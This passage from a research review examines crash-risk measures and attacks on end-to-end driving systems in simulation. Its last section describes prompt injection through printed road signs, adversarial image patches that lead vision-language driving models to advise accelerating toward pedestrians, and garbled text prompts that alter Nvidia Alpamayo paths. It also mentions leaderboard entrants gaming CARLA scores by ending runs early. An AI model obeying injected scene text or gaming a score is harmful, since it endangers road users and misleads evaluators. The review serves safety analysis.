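| No braking before impact | 50 km/h | Just over 50% |

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, where the researchers work, reports nearly the same figure for 32 km/h. According to its summary, *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), a pedestrian hit at that speed has an 18% risk of a serious injury, such as a broken bone that protrudes from the skin, and a 1% risk of death.

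These risks depend heavily on the vehicle. At 56 km/h, the risk of serious injury is 52% for a car of median height but 91% for a median pickup, whose front end is about 33 centimetres higher. At low speeds the difference is small. Monfort and Mueller think vehicle size may largely explain why US pedestrians suffer severe injuries at lower speeds than German pedestrians do. In the German data, the risk of death reaches 10% only at 56 km/h. The curve excludes children, whose height changes where the vehicle strikes them, so it can't be used to estimate their risk in a crash outside a school.

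Older curves differ. *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death* (2013) used US crashes from 1994 to 1998 and put the 10% risk of death at 39 km/h. The newer estimate is based on only 202 crashes, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but both curves rise steeply between 30 and 60 km/h. At town speeds, braking for a fraction of a second longer can therefore make a large difference to a pedestrian's risk.

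### Drifting out of the lane

A car 1.8 metres wide in the centre of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres free on each side. If it points away from the lane's direction by an angle $\theta$ and keeps going straight, it uses up a side margin $m$ in the time

$$t = \frac{m}{v\sin\theta}$$

At 50 km/h with a heading error of 3°, the car moves sideways at 0.73 m/s and reaches the lane line in about 1.2 seconds, after 16 metres of road. At 100 km/h, it reaches the line in half the time. The actual times are slightly shorter because turning the car also swings its front corner outwards, by around 12 centimetres on a 4.5-metre car.

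Unlike a heading error, a steering error keeps changing the car's heading. If the front wheels stay at a slightly wrong angle, the car's sideways distance from the planned path grows roughly with the square of the time. The car drifts very little at first and then quickly, so the early part of the departure is easy to miss.

A slow drift is easy to stop. With a gentle sideways acceleration of 2 m/s², the car in the 3° example would stop moving sideways in about 0.4 seconds, after drifting another 13 centimetres. The car therefore has time to recover, provided the next few plans contain a correction, which is why the weak corrections that Gao and colleagues saw inside junctions matter so much. In their tests, cars that failed a turn mostly left the road or hit something beside it, and only about a tenth of the failures were collisions with other vehicles.

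If the car drifts towards an oncoming car and both are travelling at 50 km/h, the gap between them shrinks by 33 metres in the 1.2 seconds the drifting car takes to reach the line. The other driver may have no warning until then.

### Braking for nothing, with a car behind

Suppose a car brakes from 50 km/h at 7 m/s² for an obstacle that does not exist. Another car follows 15 metres behind at the same speed, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to start braking equally hard. The first car stops after 13.8 metres, so the second has 28.8 metres to stop. It travels 20.8 metres before it starts braking and hits the stationary car at about 33 km/h.

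If the following driver copies the braking exactly, just later, the gap shrinks by a simple amount:

$$\text{gap lost} = \Delta v \times t_r$$

Here $\Delta v$ is the speed the first car loses and $t_r$ is the following driver's response time. With a response time of 1.5 seconds, the gap shrinks by 21 metres if the first car stops from 50 km/h and by 46 metres if it stops from 110 km/h.

Partial slowing shortens the gap to the car behind much less than a full stop does. The 16 to 32 km/h that cars typically lost in NHTSA's "phantom braking" inquiry would shorten it by 7 to 13 metres. At 110 km/h, even a one-second gap is 31 metres, which fits the regulator's finding of no collisions. A driver who is looking away, or whose vehicle brakes less well, needs a longer gap.

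### Time to collision and required deceleration

Engineers use several measures to judge how close a situation is to a crash. The best known is time to collision, the time until two road users would touch if both kept their present speed and direction. For a car approaching something straight ahead, it is the distance $d$ divided by the closing speed $\Delta v$. Required deceleration is the constant braking that would just avoid the impact, if the vehicle or object ahead does not change its speed:

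$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{\Delta v}, \qquad a_{\text{req}} = \frac{\Delta v^2}{2d} = \frac{\Delta v}{2\,\text{TTC}}$$

In the braking example, when the obstacle is 25 metres away, the time to collision is 1.8 seconds and the required deceleration is 3.9 m/s². After the normal response time, the figures are 1.3 seconds and 5.3 m/s², which the car can still achieve. After the extra delay, they are 0.6 seconds and 11.6 m/s². The car can brake at no more than 7 m/s², so braking alone can no longer prevent the crash.

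Time to collision works well when one vehicle follows another. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, regard it as a reliable input for emergency braking on motorways. Ljungbergh and colleagues tested a very simple rule, braking whenever an object was less than two seconds ahead in the car's path. When a stationary vehicle stood in the lane, a car using this rule crashed in 6% to 10% of runs, depending on which model supplied the detections. Without an added collision check, UniAD crashed in 88% of these runs and VAD in 96%. With an oncoming or crossing vehicle, the car using the simple rule crashed every time, though at a lower speed.

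Time to collision can be infinite in a dangerous situation. If a car follows 5 metres behind another on a motorway at the same speed, the gap isn't closing, so time to collision is infinite until the car in front brakes. At junctions, the paths of two vehicles may cross, but a simple calculation often predicts that they will narrowly miss each other, which also makes time to collision infinite. Westhofen and colleagues therefore advise against relying on this measure alone at urban intersections.

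Collisions with pedestrians are even harder to predict, because pedestrians can stop or turn at once. Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, tested time to collision on simulated accident data. When it marked a pedestrian as critical, it was right 99% of the time, but it found only 3% of the critical pedestrians. Their definition of "critical" was meant to include people who might walk into the car's path as well as those who did, which probably explains part of the low detection rate. Even so, a long time to collision is poor evidence that a pedestrian is safe.

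The same time to collision can also require very different braking at different speeds. A car travelling at 50 km/h, two seconds from a stationary obstacle, needs to brake at 3.5 m/s² to avoid hitting it, which is easy. At 130 km/h it needs 9 m/s², which is more than many cars can manage even on a dry road. Required deceleration reflects this difference, so it is often a better guide to whether braking can still prevent a crash.

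But required deceleration also has weaknesses. It leaves out response time, and it has to be compared with the available grip, since a car can brake at 5 m/s² on dry asphalt but not on ice. It ignores steering, which may avoid a crash when braking can't. It is zero for the close-following cars on the motorway too, because they have no closing speed. And it means little for a car drifting sideways into a cyclist, because braking may not prevent contact.

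Neither measure accounts for how severe a crash would be. Ljungbergh and colleagues score each test by impact speed. A run without a collision scores five points. A collision scores up to four, and the score falls linearly to zero at the speed the impact would have had if the car had done nothing. The 31 km/h impact in the braking example would score about 1.5. The score is sensible, but injury risk does not rise linearly with speed. Halving an impact speed of 50 km/h cuts a pedestrian's risk of serious injury from about 50% to little more than 10%.

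### Why average path error is a poor measure of danger

Average path error, the usual open-loop measure, does not account for anything around the car. Several studies have checked whether it still predicts how well a system drives. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven systems. The rank correlation between error and driving score was −0.36, which was not statistically significant. A value close to −1 would have meant that systems with lower error tended to drive better. UniAD had the lowest error of the seven and the second-worst driving score.

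Seven systems are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and very large errors seem to be a warning sign. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the model with the largest path error also drove worst. Path error is least useful for comparing systems whose errors are all fairly small. *Lao Siji* (2026) describes several ways to train openpilot's model further, and the version with the lowest path error in its group added the most at-fault failures when it drove.

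Zhang and colleagues even found that VaVAM's plans were closer to the human path in drives that ended in a collision (a median of 1.2 metres away) than in drives that the car completed (2.0 metres). This may be partly because a crash ends a drive before the car has had time to wander far from the human's route. Even so, distance from the human path clearly can't serve as a measure of danger if it is smaller in the drives with crashes.

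Open-loop scores that check for collisions and for leaving the road do better. For eight systems, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between one such score and closed-loop driving score, where +1 is perfect agreement. However, the driving score also penalises slow driving, so it doesn't measure safety alone, and the collision part of the open-loop score had a correlation of only 0.45. These scores can also miss errors that build up as the car drives. Four of the models that Gao and colleagues tested planned 86% to 95% of turns successfully from recorded positions, but passed only 9% to 68% when they had to drive the turns themselves, depending on the model and the simulator.

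Averaging hides danger even in a single plan. A plan might have eight positions, one every half second. In one version, every position is 25 centimetres too far to the right, while in another, six positions are correct and two are a metre too far to the right. Both have an average error of 25 centimetres. If a cyclist is riding 80 centimetres to the right of the car when it reaches those two positions, the first version passes uncomfortably close and the second hits the cyclist. A third version, with the same two positions a metre too far to the left, has the same average error and gives the cyclist more room, though it may put the car in front of oncoming traffic. On an empty road with a wide shoulder, none of the three would hurt anyone.

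## What happened when end-to-end driving agents were tested in simulation?

When researchers disturbed the camera images of end-to-end systems in closed-loop simulation, the simulated cars hit vehicles and pedestrians, ran red lights, or stopped and never moved again. Most of these tests use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with a public leaderboard for driving agents, the researchers' term for the systems under test. Researchers usually report the result as a single number, the driving score. Disturbed agents generally scored much lower than undisturbed ones, but the score doesn't always show what the car did. The most detailed recent test used only one route.

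### How the driving score works

The driving score is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty factor for each collision or traffic violation:

$$\text{DS} = R \times \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}$$

Here $R$ is the percentage of the route completed, $p_j$ is the factor for violation type $j$, and $n_j$ is the number of times that violation occurred. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* sets the factors at 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. Distance driven off the road does not count towards $R$. A run ends early if the car strays more than 30 metres from its route, stays blocked for 180 seconds or takes too long.

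A car that completes its route but hits two vehicles scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36. If it also hits a pedestrian, the score drops to 18. The factors are the same at any impact speed, so a gentle bump lowers the score as much as a fatal crash. Later collisions also lower the score by less than earlier ones. The first vehicle collision takes 40 points from a perfect score, the second takes 24 and the third about 14.

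Because the penalties multiply, a car can lose points by driving on. Suppose it hits four vehicles, spread evenly along the route. It scores 13 if it finishes, but would have scored 18 by stopping halfway, after two collisions. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) notes that this effect is strongest on long routes. Some entrants to the leaderboard exploited it by ending their runs early, so CARLA changed the formula in March 2025. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* adds the penalties up instead:

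$$\text{DS} = \frac{R}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

The coefficient $c_j$ is 1.0 for a pedestrian, 0.7 for a vehicle, 0.6 for a fixed object, 0.4 for a red light and 0.25 for a stop sign. The two example drives would now score about 42 and 29 instead of 36 and 18. The car with four collisions would score higher for finishing (26) than for stopping halfway (21). But a car that drives the first half perfectly and then hits two vehicles would still score higher if it stopped halfway (50 instead of 42). Scores from the two versions are not comparable, and many studies still use the older one.

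### TransFuser and InterFuser with disturbed cameras

Sahu and colleagues used the older score to test TransFuser and InterFuser in heavy simulated traffic. They disturbed only the camera images, in three ways: blur like that which sound waves can cause, distortion like that which electromagnetic interference can cause, and small digital changes meant to make object detectors report objects that are not there. They produced all three in software, without a loudspeaker or transmitter.

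Each agent drove the route once with undisturbed images and 18 times with disturbed ones. The disturbance varied in strength and affected either every image or only some. The table groups the published results by type of disturbance.

| Disturbance | Runs per agent | TransFuser score: lowest, median, highest | TransFuser collisions | InterFuser score: lowest, median, highest | InterFuser collisions |
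|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100 | 0 | 74.2 | 0 |
| Blur | 3 | 0.13, 18, 36 | 16 | 1.5, 26, 70 | 3 |
| Digital false objects | 6 | 1.1, 22.5, 60 | 20 | 35, 46, 70 | 4 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 9 | 0.26, 21.6, 100 | 15 | 12.6, 70, 100 | 6 |

TransFuser and InterFuser both did worst under continuous blur. TransFuser covered 65% of the route, had 11 collisions, ran three red lights and then got stuck, for a score of 0.13. InterFuser covered 9% of the route, spent almost half of its driving outside its lane, hit two things and ran a red light. Sahu and colleagues add that a person would notice blur this strong more easily than the other disturbances.

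The digital changes caused at least one collision in every TransFuser run. The collisions are a little surprising, since a car that registers false objects might brake too much instead, but the changes were designed to confuse object detectors, not end-to-end agents like these two.

Electromagnetic interference gave the most erratic results. TransFuser completed the route without a violation in two of the nine runs, had collisions in five, timed out in one and hardly moved in another. Stronger interference did not reliably do more harm. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the outcome depended on whether the distortion happened to cover something important in the image.

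Disturbing only some of the images was enough to cause failures. TransFuser collided in 10 of 12 runs with intermittent disturbance and 4 of 6 with continuous disturbance, while InterFuser collided in 7 of 12 and 3 of 6, respectively. Both agents scored better when blur affected fewer images, but the other two disturbances showed no such pattern. In one comparison at equal strength, for example, TransFuser scored 1.1 when the digital changes were intermittent and 23.4 when they were continuous.

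### What kind of driving caused the collisions

The detailed violation counts are more informative than the scores. In 33 of the 36 disturbed runs, the car spent no recorded time outside its lanes, yet 44 of the 64 collisions happened in those runs. Most of the crashes therefore look more like failures to brake or yield than steering failures, although the counts don't record who was at fault, and in some cases another car may have driven into the agent. Earlier attack studies on end-to-end cars mostly reported lane departures, so this result adds evidence about a less-studied kind of failure.

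The published scores also show how often the agents hit pedestrians. For instance, an agent that completed a route with one collision and scored 50 must have hit a pedestrian, because no other type of collision multiplies the score by 0.5. The scores imply that InterFuser hit a pedestrian in four of its 18 disturbed runs and TransFuser in one.

InterFuser had far fewer collisions than TransFuser overall (13 against 51), and Sahu and colleagues credit its safety controller, which limits the actions the car may take. This is plausible, and *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) also finds that other modules in an agent can affect the outcome of an attack. But the two agents differ in much more than the controller. Despite its fewer collisions, InterFuser does not seem to have stayed safe, since it ran 12 red lights to TransFuser's four and committed at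 least one violation in 15 of its 18 disturbed runs, compared with 14 for TransFuser.

### How much one route can show

All these runs took place on the same 1,130-metre route, and Sahu and colleagues report no repeats. Every result depends on comparing an agent's disturbed runs with its single undisturbed run.

InterFuser's undisturbed score of 74.2 is a poor baseline for judging the effect of disturbed images. The score was low because the agent drove slowly, made unnecessary stops and ran out of time. With disturbed images it completed the route in 16 of 18 runs, and under electromagnetic interference it scored a perfect 100 three times. Either the undisturbed run was unusually slow, or the disturbance made the agent skip some of the stops that had delayed it.

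TransFuser's one perfect undisturbed run is also weak evidence that it normally drives this route without collisions. An agent that had a collision in two out of three runs would still complete one in three without any. Chance alone is unlikely to explain 11 collisions in about 730 metres, but it could easily explain a score of 60, which means one collision with a vehicle.

Repeating the same test in CARLA can give different results. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) ran one scenario five times with the same random seed, which is supposed to fix the traffic. They got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the physics simulation diverged. If this is typical, whether a car crashes at all is a more consistent measure than how many times it crashes, because events after the first crash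 are less predictable.

The gap of about 20 points between identical runs is larger than the drop in many of InterFuser's disturbed runs. Seven of them scored between 60 and 70, within 15 points of its undisturbed score. TransFuser's decline is much clearer, since 16 of its 18 disturbed runs scored at least 30 points below its undisturbed run. However, the gap between identical runs comes from one scenario and might be larger or smaller on a different route.

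The tests are good evidence that disturbed camera images can cause severe failures in both agents, even with a working lidar, but weak evidence for how often this would happen or how the disturbances rank. For example, Sahu and colleagues say that stronger digital changes did more damage, but this held in three of six comparisons. Two showed no difference, and in one the weaker change did more damage.

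*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) has a better test design. It averages three independent runs over the full set of routes that Sahu and colleagues took theirs from, with separate tests for a degraded camera, a degraded lidar and both together. This takes much more computing time, which is probably why attack studies rarely do it.

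### One score for stopping and crashing

TransFuser's lowest score, 0.13, came from the run with 11 collisions. Its second-lowest, 0.26, came from a run under electromagnetic interference, in which the car covered 0.26% of the route, or about three metres, and then stood still until the simulator ended the run. It committed no violation. Sahu and colleagues write that in such cases the agent left its lane and an obstacle eventually blocked it, but their violation table shows no collision and no driving outside the lane for this run.

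A stationary car can be a hazard, but it is less dangerous than a car that hits 11 things. The new formula would make the comparison between their scores more misleading. Under its penalties, the run with 11 collisions would score about 7, while the stationary car would still score 0.26.

The scores are also misleading in milder cases. InterFuser scored 74.2 on its undisturbed run, where it committed no violations but didn't complete the route. It scored 70 on five of its disturbed runs because it completed the route but ran a red light. These scores are close, although only the runs with a red-light violation put other people in danger.

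Bulat and colleagues tested this weakness without any attack. In one set of scenarios, two parked cars narrowed the road in steps until no car could get through, at which point the right decision was to stop. TFv6, a recent agent descended from TransFuser, stopped in all 12 of its runs at the blocked widths and scored 39.1 on average. SimLingo, a language-based agent, hit the parked cars in all 12 and scored 52.2, the highest of any agent tested. Failing to stop did not always lead to a higher score, however. BridgeDrive, another learned agent, also never stopped and once pushed a parked car 55 metres, but it averaged only 36.1.

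In another set of tests, an object stuck out into the lane but always left enough room to pass. CARLA's rule-based expert, an autopilot with direct access to the simulator's data, hit the object in all 36 runs but still scored higher than three learned agents. Only one of those three ever passed without contact, and it lost points because it often did not attempt to pass.

Bulat and colleagues propose a measure they call decision accuracy, which compares what the car did with what it should have done:

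$$\text{DA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Pr[\text{clean pass} \mid \text{passable}] + \Pr[\text{stop} \mid \text{blocked}]\big)$$

A car that always stops scores 0.5, as does one that always goes and never touches anything on a passable road. TFv6 scored 0.60, the best result among the learned agents, and the rule-based expert scored 0.74. BridgeDrive scored 0.26, despite having one of the higher driving scores. Someone has to decide in advance which situations are passable, which is fairly simple for a gap between parked cars and more debatable for a gap in moving traffic. For attack studies, the measure would at least distinguish a car that stops needlessly from one that drives into something. Reporting collisions, violations and route completion separately would give much of the same information without a new measure.

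### An earlier test of ST-P3

*RobustE2E* (2024) went beyond recorded data and tested ST-P3, a camera-only end-to-end model, in closed-loop driving. The tests covered long and short routes in one town in the CARLA simulator, in clear weather, in heavy rain at night and on wet roads at sunset. Digital noise added to the camera images cut the average driving score from 88.2 to 29.5 over six experiments. Without the noise, the car reached its destination almost every time with only minor lane deviations. With it, the car spent about 27% of its driving outside its lane. In one drive, it swayed, veered left and hit an oncoming vehicle head-on. In another, it crossed to the far side of the road and got stuck there until time ran out.

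Six experiments in varied weather are better evidence than a single run, but the sample is still small. The steering failures differ from the results of Sahu and colleagues' tests, where most collisions happened in the lane. ST-P3's lack of lidar may explain part of the difference, but the disturbances and routes also differed.

*RobustE2E* also tested UniAD, but only on recorded data. Averaged over several attacks, the error in the planned path rose from 1.08 to 1.72 metres for UniAD and from 1.58 to 2.88 metres for ST-P3. The paper attributes UniAD's smaller increase to its larger number of jointly trained tasks, which can compensate for one another's errors. With just two models to compare, this is only a reasonable guess. Natural disturbances such as fog and sensor noise did considerably less damage than the attacks.

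The researchers then put a much simpler end-to-end model on a small robot car, which drove on a miniature road network of about six square metres. They assumed the attacker had already broken into the car's software. Very small changes to the images made the car veer off its path. The researchers conclude from this and the CARLA results that complete driving systems amplify a model's weaknesses. Errors can build up in a closed loop, but these experiments don't measure amplification, because the robot car used a different model from the tests on recorded data and the researchers didn't score its driving.

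### UniAD, VAD and other newer agents

UniAD and VAD make many mistakes in closed-loop tests even without an attack. Bench2Drive, a widely used set of 220 short CARLA routes, presents one difficult situation per route. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) reports driving scores on it of 45.8 for UniAD and 42.4 for VAD, which successfully completed only 16% and 15% of the routes. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) raises the scores to 74 and 75 by adding a new planner to the same two models, though they still fail on about half of the routes. On the different scenarios in *DriveE2E*, UniAD scored 77.6 without that planner. A driving score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test it came from, and a drop of 30 points means something different for an agent that starts at 46 than for one that starts at 100.

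The test software can distort these results as well. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) shows that Bench2Drive's default controller can replace a model's steering with an angle towards the next target point on the route. Target points in the test can also differ considerably from those in the model's training data. Both problems affect UniAD and VAD, though to very different degrees. In an attack study, such a controller could keep a car on course even after altered images had ruined the agent's plan, making the agent look more robust than it is.

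The clearest closed-loop comparison of these two models uses hostile traffic rather than altered images. In *Driving in Corner Case*, Geng, Du and colleagues (2025) generated realistic camera images for more than 500 recorded traffic scenes. Each model first drove a scene with ordinary traffic. In a second run, one nearby vehicle followed a plausible path chosen to bring it into conflict with the model's car, for example by cutting in or braking suddenly.

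| Result | UniAD, ordinary traffic | UniAD, hostile traffic | VAD, ordinary traffic | VAD, hostile traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score (0 to 1) | 0.683 | 0.356 | 0.615 | 0.340 |
| Scenes completed | 87% | 40% | 81% | 41% |
| Collision avoidance (1 is best) | 0.892 | 0.550 | 0.854 | 0.574 |
| Staying on the road (1 is best) | 0.976 | 0.978 | 0.929 | 0.941 |

This driving score multiplies route completion by an average that covers collisions, staying on the road, progress, time to collision and comfort, and it is different from CARLA's driving score. Both models' scores fell by almost half.

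The test conditions were difficult. The models produced a new plan only twice a second, so a car at 50 km/h travelled seven metres between plans. UniAD's object detection score on the generated images was about half its score on real ones. Geng and colleagues also give no results for a careful human or a rule-based driver in the same scenes, so some of the collisions may have been unavoidable. But the tests in ordinary traffic used the same planning rate and the same kind of images, so these two factors can't explain the whole drop.

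As in the study by Sahu and colleagues, the cars kept to the road but failed to respond properly to other road users. VAD's comfort score stayed at its maximum in hostile traffic, which suggests that it rarely braked or swerved hard before it crashed. Bulat and colleagues found a related weakness in undisturbed agents that had to turn left across oncoming traffic. In 29 cases where the gaps were too short and the agent should have waited, TFv6 waited six times, BridgeDrive three times and the other learned agents never. The rule-based expert waited only 13 times, so the task was evidently difficult. An attacker may only need to bring about a situation that exposes this existing weakness.

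The studies disagree on which model is more robust. In Geng and colleagues' tests, the performance of UniAD and VAD declined by similar proportions. *FocalAD* (2025) compared the models' planned paths and found that VAD had a lower collision rate than UniAD in ordinary recorded traffic (0.26% versus 0.63%) but a higher one in a dataset of more aggressive traffic (7.05% versus 3.95%).

Evidence on how UniAD handles altered images comes largely from tests of planned paths. In simulated snow, *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) measured an average path error of 1.18 metres and a collision rate of 0.97% for UniAD, compared with 7.69 metres and 6.58% for ST-P3. This fits the earlier finding in *RobustE2E* that UniAD is the more robust of the two. But a collision rate of about 1% in such a test does not prove that a system drives safely.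 When *Bridging Past and Future* gave its own model blank images, only 1.83% of the planned paths led to a collision. A car driving on blank images in a closed loop would presumably crash much more often.

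## Are driving systems built on language models open to further dangers?

Driving systems built on language models can fail in more ways than other end-to-end systems. An attacker can mislead either kind through its cameras, but a system that uses language may also take words in the scene as a command, react badly to a garbled instruction, write out reasoning that doesn't match its driving, or produce no usable path. Researchers have demonstrated all of these failures, but mostly on recorded data, in simulation or with small robot cars, and few of the tests measured crashes.

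Several of the tested systems are vision-language models. Unlike vision-language-action models, they output only text, such as a description of the scene and a recommended action. An unsafe recommendation affects how the car moves only if something else carries it out.

### Words in the scene taken as commands

A car needs to read some signs, and a language model can interpret almost any wording, whereas a conventional sign detector can only assign a sign to one of the categories it was trained on. This helps with unusual notices at roadworks, but the model cannot reliably tell legitimate instructions from malicious ones. In an attack that security researchers call prompt injection, the model follows text that it should have treated only as information.

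In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested misleading signs on drones and driving systems. The signs succeeded in 81.8% of the driving tests, which used real driving photos, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026). Printed signs succeeded more than 87% of the time against a small robot car in a university building, according to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*.

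The attack could work even when the model detected the people in the scene. In one example, a driving model braked for a scene with pedestrians but chose a risky manoeuvre when the sign was present, although people were crossing. The robot car's model identified the risk of a collision in its reasoning but still went ahead. A safety test that only checked whether the system had detected the obstacle would have missed this failure.

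The success rates apply to signs that the researchers had refined to mislead the systems. Plain text signs often had no effect, and small differences in appearance could determine whether a sign worked, for reasons the team does not fully understand. The system also makes only one decision per photo, so the 81.8% rate does not show whether a moving car would have corrected itself. The robot car did move, but indoors and without traffic. Signs in several languages worked, so filtering out only English commands would not be enough.

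### Unsafe advice from three language models

An image without any readable command can also mislead these models. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) added a specially prepared image to simulated road scenes and compared how three vision-language models for driving, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, responded. They counted how often each model recommended accelerating towards a pedestrian who was crossing the road in one scene, or turning towards a concrete barrier beside a motorway lane in the other.

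| Model | Unsafe advice, normal scenes | Unsafe advice, altered scenes | Pedestrian mentioned, normal scene | Pedestrian mentioned, altered scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% of frames | 76.0% | 92.3% | 21.2% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 73.5% | 89.7% | 34.8% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 48.2% |

The models' overall rates of unsafe advice are too close together to rank them. LeapVAD mentioned the pedestrian most often in the altered scene, but it still recommended accelerating in 68.4% of the frames at the crossing. It must therefore have done both in at least a sixth of those frames. The true overlap might be smaller, because the researchers' keyword search could have counted a statement that no pedestrian was present as a mention.

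The unsafe advice typically lasted six to eight frames in a row, or about three seconds. At 30 km/h, the speed in the pedestrian scene, a car covers 25 metres in that time, which is more than it needs to stop. A system that ignored isolated odd outputs would therefore not have filtered out the error.

These percentages describe what the models recommended, not how often they crashed, and Fernandez and colleagues report no collisions. The connection to driving is especially doubtful for OmniDrive, because the part that plans its path does not use the reasoning text, as Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. Its written advice could be wrong while its path was safe, or the other way round.

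The same group then tested whether an attacker needs to know which model a car uses. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026), images prepared for one of three models kept 73% to 91% of their effect on the other two. A manufacturer therefore gets little protection from using a different model than its competitors. But all three models are open-source and use only cameras, so the result may not carry over to commercial systems with other sensors.

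### Robot cars that failed to finish

*Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduces an attack called CAD and reports a 61% fall in route completion on real vehicles. The vehicles were two small robot cars on a purpose-built track. The share of completed runs fell from 72.22% to 11.11%, a drop of 61 percentage points, or about 85% in relative terms. There were only 36 runs, but chance is very unlikely to explain such a large difference. However, more than a quarter of the runs without the attack also failed, and an unfinished run on a miniature track is not equivalent to a crash on a road.

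The study also scored models on how well they answered questions about driving scenes. Under the strongest disturbances, one of these scores fell from 44.9 to 35.6 for Dolphins and from 53.6 to 47.0 for a model called DriveLM. These declines look moderate next to the robot cars' results, though the tests are too different to compare directly. A fairly small drop in answer quality does not show that a model will drive safely.

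### Garbled text and Nvidia's Alpamayo models

Language models for driving also receive text directly, for example as a standard instruction or a navigation command. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) slightly garbled this text without changing its meaning and left the camera images unchanged. They tested Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5, two vision-language-action models from Nvidia that write out their reasoning.

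The researchers measured reasoning and path separately. For the reasoning, another language model compared the new text with the original on four points: the object that matters, its relation to the car, the risk it poses and the planned action. The researchers also recorded when the reasoning at least doubled in length or disappeared completely. To avoid blaming the attack for mistakes the model makes anyway, they compared the path error with and without garbled text, and counted an attack as successful in the open-loop test only if it added more than a metre of error.

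The open-loop test used 195 recorded scenes. The collision rates below cover only the scenes where the attack had the stated effect, and compare paths planned with clean text to paths planned with garbled text.

| Model and effect | Scenes affected | Collision rate, clean to garbled text | Change in shortest time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1: path changed | 33.6% | 9.8% to 15.6% | −145 ms |
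| Alpamayo 1: meaning of reasoning changed | 83.6% | 8.6% to 7.7% | −5 ms |
| Alpamayo 1: reasoning at least doubled in length | 24.8% | 9.1% to 6.7% | −125 ms |
| Alpamayo 1: no reasoning | 4.7% | 6.7% to 8.9% | +101 ms |
| Alpamayo 1.5: path changed | 11.5% | 0% to 10.7% | −132 ms |
| Alpamayo 1.5: meaning of reasoning changed | 42.2% | 4.9% to 4.9% | −54 ms |
| Alpamayo 1.5: reasoning at least doubled in length | 10.2% | 5.1% to 10.1% | −72 ms |
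| Alpamayo 1.5: no reasoning | 8.8% | 5.8% to 11.6% | −17 ms |

Changing the reasoning was much easier than changing the path, but it had little effect on collisions, while changing the path did more harm. The researchers could try up to 100 versions of the text for each scene, so the rates in the second column show what a persistent attacker might achieve, not the effect of a single garbled instruction.

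Some of the results are based on very few scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's path changed in about 22 scenes, so a collision rate of 10.7% in those scenes means two or three collisions. When its reasoning disappeared, the increase in collisions amounted to about one scene. Teymoorianfard and colleagues suggest that the extra training given to Alpamayo 1.5 makes it more robust overall but more dangerous when an attack succeeds. The greater robustness is well supported, but the claim about danger depends on a few collisions.

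Their closed-loop test used 50 simulated drives. Each time the model ran, it received one randomly garbled text, with no search for the most harmful version. Here an attack on the path counted as successful if the car's position error grew by more than half a metre for at least four steps in a row. Attacks succeeded in 72% of drives with Alpamayo 1 and 48% with Alpamayo 1.5, or 32% and 20% with a threshold of three metres. The researchers subtracted the error of an undisturbed drive, but two undisturbed drives can also differ by chance, so random variation may account for some of the successes.

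Crashes were much rarer than changed paths. Alpamayo 1 had about three or four more collisions in the 50 drives, a rise of 6 to 8 percentage points. The researchers also examined what happened just before incidents. For Alpamayo 1, they looked at four drives with a collision, one in the wrong lane and six off the road. For Alpamayo 1.5, they looked at two drives in the wrong lane and two off the road, but no collisions. Wrong-lane and off-road incidents started 0.4 to 1.3 seconds earlier, on average, when the text was garbled.

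Garbled text did not make every kind of incident more frequent. Alpamayo 1.5 often left the road even with clean text, and some disturbances made it do so less often. This is poor evidence of robustness, since a car already heading off the road may stay on it simply because something changed its course.

The closed-loop figures for reasoning are less reliable because the main text and an appendix give different numbers for what appears to be the same setting. The main text puts the success rate for changing the meaning of the reasoning at 48% to 62% for Alpamayo 1 and 40% to 44% for Alpamayo 1.5, while the appendix gives 78% to 90% and 76% to 82%. Both sets of figures show that such changes were common.

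Teymoorianfard and colleagues mention speech recognition errors, caused by noise or an unfamiliar accent, as a way garbled text could reach a real car. But most of their tests altered the standard text that accompanies each request to the model. A car would presumably store this text with its software, so an attacker would need access to the system to change it. Navigation commands are a more plausible source of garbled text because they may come from a passenger. Garbling these commands changed Alpamayo 1.5's path in 12.4% of the recorded scenes.

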